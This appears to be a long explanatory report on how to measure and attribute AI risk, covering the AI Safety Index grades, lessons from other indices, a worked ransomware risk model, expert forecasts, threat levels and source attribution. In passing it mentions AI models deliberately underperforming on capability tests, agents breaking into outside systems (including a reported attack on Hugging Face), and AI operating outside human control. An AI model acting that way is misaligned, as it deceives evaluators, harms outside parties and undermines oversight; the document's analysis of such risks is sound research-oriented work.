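The builder of an index can test how much their judgements matter by changing them and seeing whether the ranking changes. The OECD did this for 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight indicators. It compared five ways of weighting the indicators, using the same data each time. Finland came first or joint first every time, while South Korea ranged from second to sixth and Norway from fifth to sixteenth. A reader could trust that Finland was a leader, but Norway's position depended mostly on the method.

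A more thorough test recalculates the index thousands of times with different plausible weights, scaling methods and indicators. The builder then publishes a range of ranks for each country or company instead of a single rank.

A stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing, so the OECD also recommends comparing an index with outcomes it doesn't include. For example, if an index is meant to measure how easy it is to start a business, countries with high scores should have more new businesses.

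### The AI Safety Index

The best-known index of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, known incidents and military use.
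- Safety frameworks (4) covers companies' published rules for managing severe risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers transparency, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0 and an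 F 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
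| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The index grades companies on their conduct and does not estimate the size of the threat from their models. Anthropic has the best grade, although it built Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Mistral, whose models are less capable, came last. The index's "current harms" domain includes some results, such as how models behave on safety benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much damage a model could do.

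### How far the grades depend on the method

Changing the domain weights would hardly affect the order of the top four companies, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. Using a geometric mean would hardly affect the order either, since the published letter grades give about 2.45 for Anthropic, 2.05 for OpenAI and 1.87 for Google DeepMind. The other six companies all have an F in existential safety, so their geometric means would be zero if every F counted as 0.

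Lower positions are much less certain. Only 0.01 separates Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud. xAI came seventh largely because it failed the current harms domain, where both Chinese companies got a C-. Without that domain, xAI would be about level with them or slightly ahead.

A lower grade than in the previous edition may partly reflect changes in the indicators and the review panel. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C in the new scorecard, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and its grade is still listed as a C+ in the text of the new edition. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators on current harms, covering safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel.

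The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether an average of 2.0 means that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, but the institute could publish the grades without names, or at least their range. Comparisons between domains are also weaker than comparisons between companies, because not every reviewer graded every domain. Existential safety has the lowest grades, perhaps partly because stricter reviewers graded it.

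Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Companies can use their answers to report unpublished good practices, as Meta and Google DeepMind did by sharing details of their whistleblowing policies. But disclosure can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use of the model, and the institute now recommends that the company assess the risks before such use. Reviewers had less to criticize at companies that disclosed nothing on this point.

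Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing information. When they found little about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some wrote that there was not much to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies.

The publisher is an advocacy organization, which matters most in the choice of indicators. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which the institute organized. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could reasonably reject that policy and still manage its models well.

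Both indicators belong to the information sharing domain. If reviewers weighted that domain's ten indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points, which is far more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Because reviewers chose their own weights, nobody outside the panel can say whether this difference decided fifth place.

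Some indicators overlap. The Future of Life Institute notes that its indicator for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed around a 2024 summit in Seoul, correlates directly with its safety frameworks domain, so a company that publishes a framework can get credit for it twice.

The institute has partial answers to these objections. It leaves the grading to reviewers whom it says it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It publishes the evidence they saw, so critics can regrade the companies and compare the results. The reviewers grade each company against written standards instead of against the other companies, so adding a company doesn't lower the others' scores. They also get a summary of Chinese law, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary public commitments than American ones. The standards are loose, though. In governance, a C requires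 "basic accountability mechanisms", and a B requires defined roles but allows "minor gaps".

The institute acknowledges more serious limitations. It relies mainly on public information, so it often can't tell whether a company that discloses little is also doing little. It can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume their reports are true. It has almost no information on some important practices, such as spending on securing model weights, and it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. Its measures of current harm leave out many effects that are hard to count or attribute.

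### Better scores without better practice

Once a score affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to improve it in the easiest way available. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them as targets.

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In India it examined only Mumbai and Delhi, so the government could gain places by simplifying procedures in those two cities. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms were real, but the ranking couldn't show whether businesses elsewhere had benefited. The World Bank ended the index in 2021, after investigators found that its staff had altered data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia.

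The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Most of these would require real changes, such as stopping OpenAI's leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group, or establishing an independent audit at Google DeepMind. But a company could follow other advice with little change in practice, for example by publishing a framework with vague thresholds or a whistleblowing policy that managers ignore.

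A company can raise its score with little effort by signing safety commitments. Four companies have no published safety framework, and according to the Future of Life Institute they gained points in that domain only for signing such commitments. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic.

The index has some protection against this because it sometimes assesses a company's conduct as well as its documents. For example, it grades a company's whistleblowing policy separately from its record with whistleblowers. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. A monitoring body could also change some of its questions each year so that companies couldn't prepare for them, but this would make results harder to compare over time.

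Improvements that exist only on paper can still be useful. If a company publishes a whistleblowing policy only to get a better grade, its employees can cite that policy when they report a problem.

There is little evidence so far that the index has changed what companies do. Five of the nine have published or updated safety frameworks, but the institute itself links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ after it published a more detailed framework, but the same deadlines could explain why it did so. Other changes went against the index's advice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and xAI stopped answering the survey. Stronger evidence would be a change that no law required, made soon after a bad grade, with company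 records showing that the grade was the reason.

### Whether a preparedness index predicts outcomes

An index of epidemic preparedness has had a good test against outcomes, which no AI index has had yet. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, along with their health systems, international commitments and general risks such as political instability. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th.

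COVID-19 began to spread within months. By the end of 2021 the United States had recorded about 2,500 deaths per million people, and New Zealand about 10. New Zealand is a remote island country that could close its borders, so this comparison alone is weak evidence, but larger studies also found that the index predicted badly.

Haider and colleagues (2020) compared index scores with how quickly countries detected their first case and with deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlation between scores and deaths was 0.31. It should have been negative, since better-prepared countries would be expected to have fewer deaths. Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, the index didn't significantly predict deaths, whereas the share of people aged 65 or over did. The Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment organized through the World Health Organization, did no better.

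These results have two weaknesses. Countries with good laboratories and death records count more of their COVID-19 deaths, so a well-prepared country can appear to have done worse than it did. Rich countries also tend to have both high index scores and older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

A larger study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) dealt with both problems. It covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, used estimated infections instead of reported ones, and adjusted death rates among the infected for factors such as age. Neither preparedness index was meaningfully associated with infection rates or with death rates among the infected. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, but the study was observational, so it can't establish that trust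 reduced them.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *BMJ Global Health*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include COVID-19 deaths not recorded as such. After adjusting for age and national income, they found that countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality (regression coefficient −0.21, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08). They found this using estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but couldn't reproduce it with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Several of the researchers had also worked on the index.

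The index's defenders argue that it measures a country's capacity and was never meant to forecast whether leaders would use it. That is a fair reply to anyone who read the ranking as a prediction, but it also means the index left out much of what mattered in the pandemic. The data did include some warning signs that the overall ranking hid. The United States ranked near the bottom for access to health care but still came first overall, because the index added up weighted scores and high scores in other areas made up for the low one.

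The studies suggest that the index was at best a weak predictor, and that even the direction of the relationship depends on how researchers estimate deaths. A similar gap could exist between an AI company's written framework and what its managers do when a rival is about to release a better model.

Testing an AI index in the same way would be harder. With 177 countries, a correlation of about 0.15 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With nine companies it has to reach about 0.67, so the test would detect only a very strong relationship. A company that runs many powerful agents will also probably have more incidents than one that runs a few weak ones, even if it is more careful with each. This makes it hard to judge an index by cases such as that of OpenAI, which led the risk assessment domain in the edition published in July 2026, the month its agents attacked Hugging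 Face. A fair test would compare incidents with the amount of use, such as the hours that agents spend working with access to outside systems, but outsiders don't have those figures.

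## Estimating the size of the threat

To estimate the danger from AI rather than just grade companies' behaviour, a monitoring body has to work out how often harmful events will happen and how much damage they will cause. Many of the worst possible events have never happened, so it can't estimate their frequency by counting past cases. It can instead break the danger into smaller quantities and combine them in a model, or ask experts to judge the danger as a whole. The models also rely heavily on expert judgement, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

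### Modelling a risk in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws on nuclear safety and finance. It multiplies how often someone starts a harmful chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the harm that results. The aim is an estimate, such as a 10 per cent chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year, that a regulator can compare with a fixed limit. The FAA already sets a limit of this kind for aviation, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

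To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose criminal groups attack hospitals with ransomware, which keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays.

Step 1 is to choose the scenario. Murray and colleagues list combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, 560 in their cyber example, and keep those that are plausible and representative. This selection favours familiar attacks over new ones that AI might make possible. They think this is acceptable for forecasts about the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the danger.

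In step 2, the modeller splits the scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate, such as the number of groups and the chance of getting into a hospital's network. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with tests of AI models. But if experts picture different attacks, their combined estimate may not describe any real attack.

Step 3 is to estimate what each quantity would be without AI, based on past attacks and expert review. In the example, 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, for a total of 1,000. Each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of entering the network, then a 25 per cent chance of taking control of it, then a 40 per cent chance of encrypting the files. The overall chance of success is therefore 2 per cent, or 20 successful attacks a year. Each causes $2 million in damage, for a yearly total of $40 million.

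Murray and colleagues tested their review process by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though he was only one reviewer.

Step 4 is to choose indicators of what AI can do. The researchers use benchmarks because trials that compare people with and without AI help are expensive and soon go out of date. A benchmark also goes out of date once the best models get nearly everything right, because their scores are then too close to show which model is better.

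In step 5, experts link the indicators to the quantities in the model. They imagine an AI model that reliably solves one benchmark task, and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate each quantity if criminals had full access to that model. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from test results to risk. For one such AI model, the invented estimates might look like this:

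| Quantity | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | 20 to 45 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 | 40 to 160 |
| Chance of entering the network | 20% | 30% | 20% to 45% |
| Chance of taking control of it | 25% | 30% | 20% to 45% |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 40% | 40% | 32% to 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million | $1.25 million to $5 million |
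| Damage per year | $40 million | $216 million | $63 million to $740 million |

The best guess for yearly damage is 5.4 times the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides such increases into more attacks, a higher chance of success, and larger or better-defended victims. In this estimate, there are 2.4 times as many attempts, each is 1.8 times as likely to succeed, and each success does 1.25 times as much damage. The growth in attempts contributes most, so hospitals might gain more from filtering mass attacks than from measures against a few skilled intruders.

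Step 6 combines the ranges. Multiplying all the low values gives $13 million and multiplying all the high ones gives $3.6 billion, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation allows for this by drawing a random value for each quantity from its range, multiplying the values, and repeating the process thousands of times. The range in the table assumes that the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, in which a value is as likely to be more than double the best guess as less than half of it. On these assumptions, damage has about a 13 per cent chance of exceeding $500 million. Murray and colleagues apply the same principle using distributions with fixed upper and lower limits.

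Some steps have alternative routes. If a group can enter by a phishing email with a 20 per cent chance, or through a software flaw with a 12.5 per cent chance, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.125) = 0.30

This formula also assumes that the quantities are independent, which is often wrong. An expert who thinks AI is very useful to criminals will probably give high values for several of them. The researchers therefore take all the values in each run from the same expert, which preserves this pattern. But they don't model the likelihood that easier crimes attract more criminals.

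The method's ranges also leave out extreme losses, such as a rare attack that costs a hundred times the average, because they describe uncertainty about average damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such attacks separately. Tests may also understate what an AI model can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the model deliberately did badly. This would lower every estimate based on those tests, and the researchers expect it to matter more than any other source of uncertainty.

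The method also doesn't produce a figure for the total risk from AI. Each scenario needs so much detail that it can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so a full set would be very expensive. To save time, the researchers have tried using language models in place of experts. The models' estimates closely followed the trend of one of two human groups, but agreement between people and models doesn't show that either is right.

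### Structured expert judgement

Experts in an ordinary meeting tend to defer to whoever is senior or confident. The Delphi method avoids some of this by collecting anonymous answers, showing everyone the results and reasons, and letting them revise their answers over several rounds. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers, then answer again before the organizers combine the results. Each expert gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Asking for the extremes helps reduce overconfidence.

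These procedures remove misunderstandings and expose disagreement, but they can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. The choice of experts and the wording of the questions therefore still matter a great deal.

#### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the following five years. In three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If organizations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. With "pragmatic" safeguards, which the study did not specify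 further, that figure fell to 12 per cent.

"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. MIT FutureTech's severity scale puts threats to the existence of humanity in the same category. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of outcomes including mass harm that "could kill millions", but its opening summary did not mention the financial threshold. Experts gave a single estimate, 21.5 per cent, for all these kinds of harm, so readers cannot work out how likely they thought more than a million deaths was.

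It would also be wrong to combine the 18 figures, because the categories overlap and one AI-assisted biological attack could count under several of them. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

The panel probably leaned towards concern. Many members volunteered or came through professional networks, and each rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Someone who thinks a risk is trivial is less likely to specialize in it. The members were also experts on AI risk without proven records as forecasters. The confidence interval around the highest figure, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, mainly shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar people, so it does not correct for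 these problems.

The study gives good evidence of what this community worries about, although the intervals for the top five risks overlap too much to rank them. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarize belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

#### Forecasts of AI's share of catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a much higher threshold, a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity (about 800 million people) dies within five years. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests.

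The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains an assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of such an AI catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

The institute also asked about catastrophes of this size from any cause, and divided each expert's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. The median expert attributed about 67 per cent of the total risk this century to AI under rapid progress, but about 30 per cent under slow progress. Quoting the 67 per cent without mentioning that it assumes rapid progress would therefore mislead readers. The share also depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some experts thought AI would play a part in almost any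 future disaster, while others counted dangers such as war and disease as largely separate. A high share does not show that the risk from AI is large, because the total risk may be small.

A question with a lower threshold allows a rough comparison with the Delphi study. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16 per cent by 2031, which is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for a single category of risk, even though 50 deaths are enough to count here. Part of the gap may arise because the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, and includes harm to rights and institutions. But the gap also suggests that the Delphi figures are high, or at least depend strongly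 on who answered and how.

The superforecasters gave the same event a 70 per cent chance by 2050, so on this question they were more worried than the AI experts. Their track records come mostly from questions that resolve within a year or two, and it is uncertain how well their forecasting skill carries over to 2050 or 2100.

#### A survey of national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. About 87 per cent had worked for the US government. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 per cent. Some of this disagreement may come from the wording, since "operating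 outside human control" could describe both an agent that briefly ignores its limits and a system that nobody can shut down.

In the report, 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. These were the 45 per cent who chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit and the 16 per cent who chose the same range for both. Only the first group clearly considered the risk too high, because someone who chose 1 to 5 per cent twice might think the risk is 2 per cent and accept up to 4.

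The institute recruited people through its networks and their suggestions, and 111 of 350 invitations led to a completed survey. The sample may therefore overrepresent people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute supported the project, and two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, so its results are not a fully independent check on the forecasts. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, a day before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, so publicity about it can't explain the high figures.

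The survey is more useful for what practitioners know about their own institutions. They largely agreed that government has no framework for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control. Without such a framework, a better probability estimate won't help much.

### Turning a judgement into a public level

Governments have dealt with this problem in counterterrorism, where they publish a simple level in place of a detailed assessment. The British and American systems both had five levels but worked differently:

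| | UK threat level | US colour code, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) | At first the Attorney General, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with other senior officials |
| What it described | How likely an attack is | How likely and how serious an attack might be |
| What it triggered | Police and managers of sensitive sites review security; the public has no set duties | Federal agencies took planned precautions; states, cities and companies could choose whether to follow |
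| When it ended | No expiry date, but regular reviews | No expiry date |

JTAC has staff from the police, intelligence agencies and government departments, and sets the threat level independently of ministers. On 30 April 2026 it raised the level from "substantial" to "severe", which means that an attack is highly likely in the next six months, according to the Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026). The increase came after a stabbing that week in Golders Green, north London, but the Home Office said that the threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing terrorists had already been rising for some time.

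The highest level, "critical", can lead to much stronger measures. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, JTAC raised the level to critical, and the government sent soldiers to guard important sites so that armed police could work elsewhere. Four days later, after several arrests, JTAC lowered the level.

The American system began in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its colours ran from green for low risk to red for severe risk. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and after early 2004 it never changed. Airports stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended. Travellers heard the same warning every day, without being told what had changed or what to do. Each time the national level had risen to orange, cities had also paid for police overtime, often without being told which places were in danger.

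The system also lost credibility because politicians controlled it. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had urged him to raise the threat level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political. The level did not change, and the colleagues denied a political motive. The public had no way to check the evidence for any decision.

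A 2009 review found widespread indifference and a lack of public confidence. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend precautions, and expire on a stated date unless officials extend them.

A monitoring body for AI might declare a "high" ransomware threat level when its model gives more than a 10 per cent chance of $500 million in damage over the next year. It would publish the test results and assumptions behind that estimate, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Hospitals would agree in advance to add security staff at that level, and developers would agree to restrict their models' hacking abilities to vetted users. The level would lapse after six months unless new evidence supported it.

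The threshold for taking precautions should depend on their cost. If they cost $20 million and would prevent $200 million of damage in a bad year, they are worth taking when the chance of a bad year exceeds 20/200, or 10 per cent. A cheap precaution, such as checking backups, would justify a lower threshold than halting a model's release. A single threat level for all AI dangers would be hard to use because the right response to ransomware is very different from the right response to a biological threat.

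### Checking the estimates

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. To check this, a monitoring body has to state each estimate as a probability with a deadline and record what happened. Terms such as "highly likely" are too vague to check unless they are tied to numbers. British intelligence analysts use a scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent. If JTAC means the same when it calls an attack "highly likely" at the "severe" threat level, attacks should follow in eight or nine of every ten separate six-month forecasts made at that level.

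Comparing warnings with later attacks can mislead, because a warning may lead police to stop an attack, which makes a correct forecast look wrong. The record should therefore include foiled plots. A single failure is also weak evidence that an agency's judgement is poor. Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) lowered its then-secret threat level in May 2005, about six weeks before suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. A parliamentary committee later concluded that the decision had not been unreasonable on the evidence available. Only a long series of judgements could show whether JTAC systematically underestimates danger.

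No record is long enough to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent. The first would give ten years without a catastrophe a probability of about 90 per cent, and the second about 99 per cent. A quiet decade would therefore favour the second analyst's estimate by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 300 quiet years to rule out an annual chance of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and AI changes far too quickly for the early years to be much use in estimating the risk in later ones.

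Forecasters can instead test themselves on events that happen more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and to $31 billion if it is rapid. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before the results of experiments on how much AI helps attackers. One of their models predicts a large rise in some ransomware attacks once AI masters a particular benchmark, and security firms should be able to see such a rise. Success on these questions would make a forecaster more credible, but someone who predicts cybercrime losses well can still be badly wrong about extinction.

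Near misses provide evidence closer to the catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used them since 1979 to study the risk of reactor accidents. Its analysts calculate the probability that an actual fault would have damaged the reactor core, given the safeguards that still worked. In 2002, for example, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Nobody was hurt, but the analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000 for the year before the discovery.

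The same calculation could work for AI. Suppose agents break into outside systems 20 times a year, and investigators judge that each break-in had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The expected rate is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 disasters a year, or one every 50 years. If developers reported only half of the break-ins, the true rate would be twice as high. Investigators would have to guess how often a safeguard fails against an agent that may be looking for ways around it, whereas nuclear analysts have decades of data about pumps and valves. Developers also report few near misses under current laws, and a new kind of disaster might occur without any beforehand.

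## Dividing a total threat among its sources

An estimate of the total threat, such as the $216 million a year in the ransomware example, does not show where the threat comes from. A regulator choosing what to restrict also needs to know how much each developer, model, type of user or practice (such as releasing a model without outside tests) contributes. These are different ways to divide the same total, so their shares can overlap. If one company's models play a part in 40 per cent of the damage and professional criminals in 70 per cent, some damage is counted in both figures, because some of the criminals use that company's models.

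Food safety researchers, atmospheric scientists and climate analysts have all had to divide a total among its sources, but they have kinds of data that hardly exist yet for AI.

### Matching bacteria to foods

Salmonella bacteria live in chickens, pigs, cattle and other animals, and cause food poisoning in people. Most patients never learn which meal made them ill, so investigators can't add up the cases from each food. But Salmonella has many strains, and some are more common in one animal than in another. Laboratories identify the strains in patients, animals and food, and statisticians compare those from patients with the rest.

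The simplest version, known as the Dutch model, divides the human cases of each strain among the sources in proportion to how common the strain is in each. *Molecular source attribution* gives the example of a strain with frequencies of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 in three sources. These add up to 1.4, so the first source gets 0.8/1.4, or 57 per cent, of the cases, and the others get 36 and 7 per cent.

This ignores how much of each food people eat. The Hald model, which researchers developed for Denmark, includes it. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods* gives the basic equation:

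λᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ × Mⱼ × qᵢ × aⱼ

Here λᵢⱼ is the expected number of human cases of strain i from food j. Food sampling gives pᵢⱼ, how common the strain is in that food, and consumption data give Mⱼ, the amount people eat. The unknowns are qᵢ, which reflects how easily the strain makes people ill, and aⱼ, which reflects how easily the food passes bacteria on. Statisticians look for values of qᵢ and aⱼ that make the total expected cases from all foods fit the number of patients with each strain. They treat that number as a Poisson variable to allow for chance variation.

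Suppose a strain turns up in 4 per cent of egg samples and 1 per cent of pork samples. People eat twice as much pork, but eggs pass on bacteria three times as easily. The relative contributions are 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 for eggs and 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 for pork, so of 70 patients with this strain, the model assigns 60 to eggs and 10 to pork. The Dutch model would assign 56 and 14.

The Hald model has more unknowns than observations. With 20 strains and 5 foods, there are 20 patient counts but 25 values of q and a to estimate. *A Review on Microbiological Source Attribution Methods of Human Salmonellosis* describes the model as overspecified for this reason, so statisticians have to add assumptions, for example that some strains are equally infectious. The method also depends on the foods having different mixes of strains. If eggs and pork carried the same strains in the same proportions, nobody could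 tell from the patients' strains which food was responsible. And if nobody samples a food, the model attributes its cases to sampled foods that share its strains.

### Following a gas back to its origin

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer, and countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end its production by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that the amount in the atmosphere fell about half as fast after 2012 as in the ten years before. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes), or 25 ± 13 per cent. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might explain part of the slower decline, so the true rise could have been up to 50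 per cent smaller.

The first clue to the source came from an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where high autumn readings of CFC-11 began after 2012 to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. Montzka and colleagues used a wind model to trace the air back from the times of high readings and found that it had come from eastern Asia. They thought new, unreported production was a likelier explanation than leakage from old foam, which would have required the leakage rate to double in 15 years.

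Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. In this kind of analysis, a model of the winds gives the amount by which a tonne of gas from each area would raise each reading. In simplified form:

reading above background = h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + hₙxₙ + error

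The wind model supplies each h, and the researchers estimate the emissions x from each area that best fit all the readings together. Rigby and colleagues found that emissions from eastern mainland China were 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

Rigby and colleagues attributed "at least 40 to 60 per cent" of the global rise to eastern China. The share is uncertain partly because the size of the global rise is uncertain. Dividing eastern China's 7 by Montzka and colleagues' global figure of 13 gives 54 per cent, but if the global rise was only half as large, eastern China could account for all of it. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase anywhere else they could check, but many regions had no station nearby. They left the remainder unassigned instead of spreading it over the regions they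 could measure. A monitoring body for AI would often have to leave part of its total unassigned too.

Air measurements could not identify the factories. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the study couldn't determine which industry was responsible. Journalists and an environmental group had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal production sites. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

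The stations' measurements could contradict the official figures because they were made without the producers' help. Police could also notice a rise in online fraud without an AI developer's help. But a fraudulent message usually contains nothing comparable to wind direction that would link it to the company whose model wrote it.

### Producers or users

Carbon accounting has good data on the quantity of emissions, but responsibility for them is disputed. InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* assigns greenhouse gas emissions to the producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. It counts emissions from a producer's own operations and from burning the fuel it sells. On this basis, it traced 72 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement since 1751 to 122 producers.

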